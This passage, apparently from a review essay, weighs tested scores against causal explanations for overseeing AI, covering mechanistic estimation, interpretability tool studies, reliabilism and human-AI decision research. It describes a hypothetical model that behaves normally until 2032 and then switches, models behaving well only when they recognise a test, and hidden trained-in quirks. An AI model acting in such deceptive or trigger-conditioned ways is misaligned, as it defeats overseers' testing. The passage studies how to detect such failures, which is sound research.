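In symbols, M is the type of network and θ its parameters. Each input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. The explanation, π, can be at most about as long as θ. A tolerance ε sets the precision, and a sampler aiming for that precision would use 1/ε² runs. The principle is that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, such that for every ε the estimator is mechanistic, takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

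$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is a sampler's expected squared error. With ε at 0.1, the estimator may take as much time as 100 runs and has to be as accurate as their average.

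In the Center's first attempt at the principle, π could contain the right answer for G to copy out. The context prevents this because there are far too many contexts for π to list an answer for each.

The Center's argument for this is that a gap between a simple estimate and the true average must have a structural reason if it is too large to be chance. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a simple analysis predicts an average of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. Around 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which π could describe. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains that 49%, but if π specifies that only those ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. A sampler with 1,024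 runs would have a standard error of about 0.016, which is larger than the 0.01 gap.

An explanation would be no use if nobody could find it. The Center therefore has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm builds π during training and takes about as long as the training does.

### Results for random networks

In 2025 the Center reported mechanistic methods that were competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems. These problems included estimating the chance that a random direction falls on the correct side of every plane in a random set, and the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. The researchers had also made progress on networks with a single hidden layer and trained final weights, but hadn't solved that case.

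Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied deeper networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The researchers estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running any inputs through them. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, they calculated an approximate distribution of the units' activity layer by layer. They described each distribution using cumulants, a family of statistics that includes the units' averages, how pairs of units vary together, and more complicated measures.

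With 256 units in each layer, their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a slightly different class of networks, the advantage grows in proportion to the width at high enough precision. The methods did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, one method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, while that many samples would usually include no cases.

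These networks were untrained, so they did nothing useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder remaining step. The complicated statistics that present methods leave out can become important through training. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that someone with a record of the training could estimate one chess network's win rate against another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. Such an estimate would include reasons for the win rate, but nobody has yet produced one.

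### What "mechanistic" means

The Center's researchers admit that they have no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Competing with sampling* suggests a rule of thumb, which it calls "not entirely correct", that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling. The later essay instead forbids assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule also applies to the parts of a network, so if two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, one may not assume that they do so on others.

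A mechanistic estimator may choose at random what to check. Suppose the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd. A sampler divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might presume that the two kinds are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's, so it would divide the same 40 by 2³⁰ and get almost 0. The mechanistic answer is better because the true average is very close to 0. If the presumption had been false, the mechanistic answer could have been terrible. The essay's reply is that a better argument would then exist, and someone could add it as advice.

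The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. As the principle stands, that definition would be circular, because being mechanistic is one of the principle's conditions.

Other parts of the programme are even less settled. The later essay acknowledges that the Center doesn't fully understand how to describe a network's structure and use the description in even one non-trivial case. An overseer would probably care most about a tool that detects when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the essay, nobody has managed to state the hope for such a tool as a precise mathematical conjecture.

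### Explanations too large to read

Even if all of this succeeds, it may not produce an explanation that people can read. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that π could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation might contain a trillion numbers. The Center wants an algorithm to use it and has never planned for a person to do so. Erasmus and colleagues could still call it an explanation, but Räz would say it is too large to be one.

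An algorithm can be part of oversight, but the people who rely on it would receive an estimated probability. They would again be approving a system based on a number, though for very rare failures it would be a better number than a tally could provide. They would also have to trust π, because the principle doesn't require the estimator to check that π is accurate. The Center answers that a method proven to be accurate on average, over the randomness of training, wouldn't need that check. It also intends to train models against the estimate, which doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation.

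Woodward raised a similar problem for Salmon much earlier. Nobody can trace all the colliding molecules in a gas, and it is trivial to say only that they collide and somehow produce the gas's behaviour. Physicists instead make general assumptions about the molecules' speeds and forces, and derive what the gas does as a whole. Their explanation leaves out nearly all the causal detail, but it shows something a complete trace would not, which is that almost any starting arrangement would have led to the same result.

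This gives some support to using success rates as explanations, since a plan that works in 900 different simulated conditions doesn't depend on one lucky arrangement. But the physicists derive that kind of robustness from how molecules behave, whereas the tally only records it. The equivalent for the grid would be an argument from the network's layout that plan A must work whenever the transformer is sound. An operator could read that argument, which would be much shorter than a trace of every current.

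### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

People who want readable causal explanations need a way to check them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of language models by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when its prompt changes. In August 2026 they released CHIVE, an automated procedure for finding odd behaviour and running such experiments on it.

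In one case, Google's model Gemma read a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly described the range of numbers the function returns. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The explanation was that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. This is Woodward's test, with sampling used to measure the result. Comparing the error rates before and after the change of names identifies a cause, but neither rate explains the error by itself.

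The researchers then tested whether tools that read a network's internal activity would help another AI system predict such results. They used 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true, each stating that a certain edit would substantially change how often some behaviour occurred. The predictor always saw the original conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another network's activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into separate, labelled features.

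The scores below are the chance that a predictor rated a true claim above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight search for better instructions.

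The predictors did use what they read, and sometimes it made their predictions worse. In one task, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, so the predictor decided that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without those descriptions, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

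The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in 3. The predictor had to guess at causes from things that appeared together, like an operator with only the alarm log.

### Defences of reading a network's internals

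The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and ask an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such training leaves odd traces. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, the word may show up in its internal activity even when it appears nowhere in the conversation. By contrast, the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt.

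Defenders can also point out that the study covered only tools that read a network's activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also alter that activity and watch what changes, which is much closer to an intervention. The study excluded those methods because they would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. It also didn't test methods that trace a network's weights and circuits. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the causal link may be visible there, or that better tools may find it in the activity. The Alignment Research Center aims for a complete explanation that an algorithm can use, so poor results from partial, readable explanations don't count directly against its approach.

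Karvonen and colleagues tested another defence of the tools, that they suggest causes nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. Thinking of the cause was therefore not the hard part in these cases, and an overseer would get more from a tool that could identify the right guess.

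For most of the behaviours in the study, there is no need for a tool that predicts the effect of changing a prompt, because anyone who can run the model can change the prompt and count the results. Researchers already do this on a large scale. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used the CHIVE procedure on two sets of 2,000 real user prompts to produce training data.

The tools matter most when no edit to the prompt can isolate the suspected cause. A developer may suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, even though the model never mentioned one. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt would probably change the task as well, so a difference in behaviour would prove little. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools are valuable in such cases because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. But a finding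 such as "the model viewed this bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and that is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as only suggestive until the tools do better on cases that people can check.

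## The view that a tested score serves overseers without an explanation

An overseer who can't get a causal account she trusts might reasonably ask whether she needs one. People rely on many things that nobody fully understands, such as paracetamol, which has relieved pain for decades although researchers are still working out how. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, and that knowing the mechanism contributes little to that trust.

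On this view, the grid operators don't need 0.90 to explain anything. If the figure comes from good tests, it gives them enough reason to rely on the system. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Salmon's or Woodward's requirements for an explanation and still hold that approving a plan doesn't require one.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for this view in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument that doctors have often had no theory to explain why their treatments worked, so it makes little sense to hold AI systems to a higher standard. London concluded that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". A less accurate system misses more diseases, which harms patients.

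A plausible explanation can also keep a bad practice in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because the accepted theory of the disease implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually compared what happened to patients and showed that the theory was false, which did not require a better theory.

London's conclusion covers fields with poor causal knowledge, and power engineering isn't one of them. Engineers can calculate the load on a line from the laws of circuits. Operators can therefore expect a proper answer when they ask why plan A tends to work, even if the computation behind the system's recommendation is poorly understood.

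### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people generally apply this view to machine learning without saying so.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version for medical AI called computational reliabilism. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The formal statement compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that has been lucky so far:

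$$P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{reliable}) > P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{unreliable but lucky})$$

The inequality separates skill from luck, but it sets no minimum level of reliability and doesn't help anyone recognise a reliable system. Developers use four "reliability indicators" to recognise one. They compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data, check whether its results depend on some arbitrary simplification, look at its history of successes and failures, and ask experts to judge it.

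For the grid, this requires much more evidence than 900 successes in 1,000. Engineers would also need evidence that the simulator matches the real grid, and they would have to vary its assumptions, such as how often the transformer is damaged.

Expert knowledge can rule out a system that tests well. In Buijsman's example, a system rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It would fail the standard however accurate it was on a test set, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. So the account relies on some understanding of the subject. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies the standard to how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm, as well as to its results.

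Durán and Jongsma argue that the tool used to look inside an algorithm is usually another algorithm, and that a doctor shown an attractive heat map has no more reason to trust the second algorithm than the first. A defender of such tools could test them, as Karvonen and colleagues did by checking whether the tools improved predictions. The reason to trust a tool would then be its record, which is close to what reliabilists hold. Durán and Jongsma also allow transparency as one further indicator.

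They also accept that a justified belief isn't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the algorithm's result, and both put safety first. The grid operators can also trust the 0.90 and still have to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of another blackout is acceptable tonight.

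### Interpretability as a means to other ends

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) attacks the demand for explanations more directly. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of some other goal, which they would do better to pursue by whatever means work.

Buijsman identifies three such goals in Krishnan's paper. The first is justification, and Krishnan's answer is reliabilist. The second is preventing discrimination, which auditors can detect from the pattern of outcomes across groups without examining the model's inner workings. The third is reconciling a system's output with a person's judgment when they conflict, and Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough for this.

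Krishnan also points out that a causal account of a network may not justify its output. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

One advantage of a test score is that its meaning is fairly clear. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, note that if a model's expected error is low, it will probably label a new case correctly. Methods for ranking input features by "importance" lack this clarity. They often give conflicting rankings for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues think some explanations do answer a clear question, such as counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change to get a different output.

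Babic and colleagues would replace explanation with justification. In their view, an AI system needs only good reasons for its decisions, whether or not those reasons produced the decisions. They base this on American appeals courts, where judges check whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives.

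The comparison works well for judging a single decision but badly for deciding whether to keep using a system. A software fault made the grid system pick the first plan in its list. Plan A was still justified, but continuing to rely on the system was not. An overseer who can stop a system needs to know how it will behave next, and that depends on what actually caused its choice.

Another example from Babic and colleagues can also support the case for explanations. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors, then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding doesn't always produce trust, since anyone who read the rule would trust the algorithm less. That is true, but reading the rule would also reveal the problem. Auditors checking outcomes would find it only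 if they thought to sort patients by car.

### Whether statistics can establish reliability

All these arguments depend on tests being able to show that a system is reliable. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that statistics alone can't show this for a very complex model.

For any set of results, infinitely many models fit all of them but make different predictions about the next case. A success rate on a test set therefore supports a prediction only with further assumptions, such as that new cases will resemble the old ones. Scientists have the same problem, but they reduce it by preferring models with few assumptions, many of which they have also tested elsewhere. An engineer's model of a circuit, for example, uses laws that hold in many other circuits, and she can state the measurable conditions under which it should apply.

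Scorzato argues that a deep network is different. Nobody knows which details of its training affect its answers, so the full list of its assumptions has to include its initial weights and training data, and no person can review that list. Nobody can state in measurable terms where the network should work, either, so it is unclear which future cases a test covers. Scorzato concludes that a model has to be interpretable to some degree before anyone can plausibly assess its reliability.

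A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. Researchers can alter an image too slightly for people to notice and make an image classifier give the wrong answer with more than 99% confidence.

Scorzato concedes that simplicity doesn't guarantee that a theory will always hold. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found exceptions. Scorzato also concedes that complexity alone is no reason to reject a network when no simpler model can do the same job. A reliabilist could add that drug trials have served patients well even though the human body is complex.

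Computational reliabilism never relied on statistics alone, so the objection is much weaker against it than against the claim that accuracy is enough. The objection still causes it some trouble. An expert can reject a system that judges criminality from faces because she knows what the input is. But if a network takes in thousands of readings from a grid, she may be unable to tell which readings it uses, and so whether it makes sense to use them.

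Scorzato also describes a case in which none of this matters. If people can check each result independently, the model only has to propose good candidates, and the check provides the reliability. Drug discovery often works this way. Grid restoration could too, if engineers ran every recommended plan through a simulator they had good reason to trust.

### An accelerator design that nobody can follow

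Some proposals are too complicated to check. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, described a case in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them.

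If the system's last fifty designs worked, people could approve the next one without following the argument for it. This is reasonable if the new design resembles the old ones, if a failure would be tolerable and if everyone will be able to see a failure when it happens. Those conditions may not hold for an accelerator that takes years to build. The earlier fifty may also have been designs that physicists could check, in which case their success is weak evidence that designs physicists can't check will work.

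Christiano was especially concerned about training. He saw serious safety problems in rewarding a system for some measurable result, such as a company's profit, which is the obvious way to train a system whose decisions nobody understands. He wanted to reward decisions that people could recognise as good for reasons they understood.

Debate is one proposed way to achieve that. A second AI system attacks the first system's proposal, the first replies, and a human judge follows the dispute until it narrows to a point small enough for her to assess. She doesn't have to understand the whole argument, only to see that the critic, who was free to attack any step, couldn't find one that fails.

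Christiano said he was unsure whether this would work. Human judges have biases, but he was more worried that debate might favour answers that are easy to defend over answers that are true. He imagined a clever judge who knows no calculus trying to settle a dispute between two quantum physicists. He also thought society had a poor record of using debate to bridge very large gaps in expertise.

The overseer has to choose between trusting the record and refusing the design only when nobody can check the design before using it. People could check the accelerator by testing a prototype or running a trusted simulation, even if they didn't understand the argument for it. If they couldn't test it, debate could help them understand enough of the argument.

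### What a reviewer has to add

We can't learn how people behave when a score is all they see from an argument about what should justify relying on it. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it undermines either how well a model's performance carries over to new settings or how well clinicians and machines make decisions together. Experiments can measure the quality of those joint decisions.

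The results depend on what researchers measure. They can count how often the final decisions are right, measure appropriate reliance (following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong), or test whether people learn something they can later use alone. In their robot study, Cruz and colleagues asked whether people found an answer useful, which differs from all three measures.

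A little algebra shows how demanding the job is. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right with probability a. A reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong recommendations and a share r of its right ones. The final decisions are right with probability

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)\,c$$

which is greater than a only if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To make decisions more accurate, the reviewer of a system that is right 90% of the time must overturn its wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns its right ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. Below these ratios, her review makes the decisions less accurate.

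The overall record is the same 90% beside every recommendation, so it gives her a reason to accept them all but doesn't help her pick out the bad ones. She needs something that varies from case to case, such as the system's confidence in this answer or a reason she can check.

### Accuracy of joint decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

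Neither showing people the system's confidence nor showing them an explanation made a significant difference to these results. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the system.

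This is awkward for human oversight, because the systems that most need overseeing may be the ones that outperform their overseers.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53, which would put the average combination ahead of about 70% of unaided people if scores follow a bell curve. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. Among these, the combinations fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35.

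Explanations now appeared to matter. People gained more over working alone when the AI gave one, and a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). But the finding is exploratory, and experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching effect on whether the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. The finding is a good reason to run controlled trials, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

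Dividing the work looked more promising, since teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity between people and AI as one more indicator of reliability, which would let a reliabilist judge the whole team and not just the model.

### When people follow a score

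In a 2020 study, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared confidence scores with explanations. Participants used an AI system's predictions to guess from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw a confidence score for each prediction followed the system more readily when the score was high, so their reliance improved, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggested that improving accuracy also depends on whether people have knowledge the system lacks. Explanations that showed how much each attribute had contributed to a prediction didn't improve reliance in the same way.

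A single accuracy figure has surprisingly little effect on how often people agree with a model. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

People can also largely ignore a better adviser. Buijsman reports a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged hotel reviews, saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate, and could then change their minds. In the control group, accuracy was 55.5% without the AI and 53.9% with it. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. The drop in accuracy is a little puzzling, because switching at random in the other 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy by about nine points, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Either they switched to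 the AI's answer on the wrong reviews, or the AI was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw.

Professionals can do worse work with a more accurate system. Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, spent less time and made fewer clicks. If this holds elsewhere, a more accurate score could weaken oversight, and a somewhat less accurate system that people can check might serve overseers better.

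Reasons help if they make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which researchers designed explanations to do this. People relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. In another study, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on it more, and they kept doing so after its accuracy dropped.

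Most tests of standard explanation methods are much less encouraging. People who saw which features had influenced an output, or what would have changed it, usually made no better use of the system. Buijsman replies that they couldn't predict its next outputs any better either, so these displays probably hadn't explained it to them. This is a fair point, and it means that whether real understanding would help is largely untested. It also counts against Krishnan's suggestion that knowing the features is enough to reconcile a person's judgment with the system's. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The studies of checkable explanations support this claim better than the others do.

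Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, people who care only about outcomes have no objection to it. He advises against having people check finished outputs. Grid engineers, for example, could draw up the restart plan and have an opaque system search it for weaknesses. They could then explain the plan themselves, even without knowing how the system works.

### Learning from the system

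Go provides a natural comparison between seeing a system's choices and seeing its analysis. At first, professional players could study only AlphaGo's moves in its published games. Later, they could run strong open-source programs at home and examine any position. Shin, Kim and Kim analysed 1.3 million professional moves and found that the players improved after they could observe the programs' analysis, but not from seeing the moves alone.

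The players could inspect mostly numbers. The programs displayed a win rate for each candidate move and the predicted continuation. A player could try her own idea, watch the win rate fall, and play on to see why. People seem to learn well from value estimates when they can also see alternatives and experiment, which the operators looking at 0.90 can't do. But the comparison is between two periods, so easier access to a strong practice partner may account for some of the improvement.

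Schut and colleagues tried to teach more deliberately. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for concepts that human games didn't seem to contain, and picked positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters attempted some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, so they had to work from the examples.

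Four players are too few to show how well this works in general, and grandmasters are unusually good at learning chess from examples. Still, accuracy figures may not reflect this benefit. A reviewer who accepts every answer from an excellent system will make accurate decisions but may learn nothing, which matters when the system fails.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have long used scores to decide on loans. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Under the rule, it has long been insufficient to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

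The official commentary on the rule describes how a lender can derive reasons from a score. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for time in her job and 60 for her existing debts, while people who only just qualified averaged 45 and 65. She fell furthest behind on time in her job, so that is the main reason she was turned down. The method resembles the reward difference explanations of the game-playing agent, except that it compares the applicant with people who barely qualified instead of comparing a chosen action with a rejected one.

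The standard requires only that the lender name factors it actually scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Even so, the named factors can help her find and correct an error that she couldn't find from the total, such as the wrong starting date for her job.

Complex models make this harder, because they don't simply add up points. A lender might use a method such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex one around a single applicant, and take the reasons from the simple model. Babic and colleagues object that the simple model only has to match the original for this one applicant, and that the next applicant would get a different one. The letter could then give specific, easily understood reasons that aren't the ones that led to the refusal.

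## Rare failures, wide variation and unfamiliar cases behind an average

A refusal letter can give specific reasons that are wrong, so an overseer might prefer to ignore reasons and act on a well-tested average. Someone who thinks a tested record is enough will consider this safe if the tests were good. Someone who wants to know the relevant factors or the causes will reply that even a perfectly accurate average can leave out what an overseer most needs to know.

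### Equal averages with different risks

Suppose engineers score restarts in points. A cautious plan always scores 90. A risky plan scores 100 with probability 0.99, and otherwise wrecks a generator and loses 900. The risky plan's expected score is

$$0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times (-900) = 90$$

so a critic that has learned to predict the mean would give both plans a value of 90.

With few rollouts, the risky plan even looks better. Ten rollouts have a 90% chance of including no loss, which would make their average 100. The engineers would need 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the generator fail at least once.

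A defender of averages can reply that if −900 correctly measures how bad the loss is, the two plans are equally good. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the scores already reflect the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If the operators prefer the cautious plan, then −900 is the wrong score for the loss. If they consider the loss as bad as −2,000, the risky plan averages 79, and the cautious plan they prefer has the higher average.

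This reply is good, but it works only if someone chose the rewards that way. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers from XPENG Robotics and three universities trained a humanoid robot to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. The robot lost 1 point for each time step before it finished and 500 points if it failed. In an earlier stage of training, the penalty for failure equaled the average length of an attempt. Such penalties are chosen to make training work, and they needn't match how much an owner would mind a broken toaster.

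Operators who see the whole distribution of scores can apply their own attitude to risk instead of the designers'. A summary of the distribution can fail to allow this, even if it is meant to reveal risk. One common summary is the 5th percentile, the score that a plan equals or beats about 95% of the time. For the risky plan it is 100, because only 1% of restarts go wrong, so that plan looks safer than the cautious one. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is much more informative here. It is −100 for the risky plan and 90 for the cautious one.

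Some value estimates aren't averages. The robot's critic learned from many clumsy attempts, and the researchers wanted it to recognise the best recovery available from each situation, so they penalised underestimates more than overestimates. A setting τ controls this optimism, and at 0.5 the estimate is the ordinary mean. If a critic learned the restart scores with τ at 0.9, its estimates would be about 98.9 for the risky plan and 90 for the cautious plan. With τ at 0.1, its estimate for the risky plan would be about 17. The optimistic setting makes sense for teaching a robot, but an overseer who mistook the resulting estimates for averages would approve the wrong plan.

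If the engineers kept the individual scores, they can show the distribution without running more rollouts, provided they have enough scores to include the rare disaster. If the 90 came from a critic, the distribution can't be recovered from it, and someone would have to train a new critic to predict more than the mean. Even with the full distribution, the operators need to know what wrecks the generator to tell whether tonight is the one night in a hundred when it happens.

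### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. Its success rate on those tests is 100%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which overstates how precisely we know its true success rate.

There is a better calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which so long a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

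$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 300 failures in 100,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. For any large number n of failure-free trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To lower the limit to one failure in 100,000 uses, the engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

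The calculation assumes that each later use is as likely to fail as each trial was, and that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials covered only 20 patterns of storm damage, and runs with the same pattern always ended the same way, the upper limit would be about 14%.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued that very rare failures matter mainly because they can become much more common when conditions change. He imagined a model that works out the current year from whatever it reads, behaves normally before 2032, and does something completely different from then on. No number of ordinary tests run before 2032 would reveal a failure. The developers could test the model on newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice that other details don't fit.

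Hilton suggested randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the name of a future president. A few of the resulting inputs might be convincing, but probably too few for random tests to include. Testers would therefore need a mechanistic estimate of the chance of failure, worked out from the model's structure.

Engineers can also estimate a rare failure rate by deliberately sampling the dangerous cases and then correcting for how rare they are, which is called importance sampling. Suppose an ice storm hits on one night in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 simulated nights has less than a 10% chance of including one. If the engineers instead simulate 1,000 ice storms and the plan fails in 200 of them, ice storms contribute

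$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{200}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

to the overall failure rate. The method is extremely efficient, but only because somebody suspected ice storms.

Hilton's team compared methods of both kinds on small language models with one to four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event of a model rating a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The probabilities they tried to estimate lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The team ran the models a billion times to get the right answers for comparison. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that recombined parts of the models' internal activity. Both beat plain sampling.

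More samples are enough for moderately rare failures if sampling takes little compute and conditions stay the same, but for the rarest failures engineers need some idea of the cause, even if they use it only to decide where to sample. The best method in these experiments used the models' gradients for this, which measure how strongly each input word affects the output. Hilton acknowledged that this makes the distinction between testing a model from outside and looking inside it less clear.

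### Estimates of victory in lost games of Go

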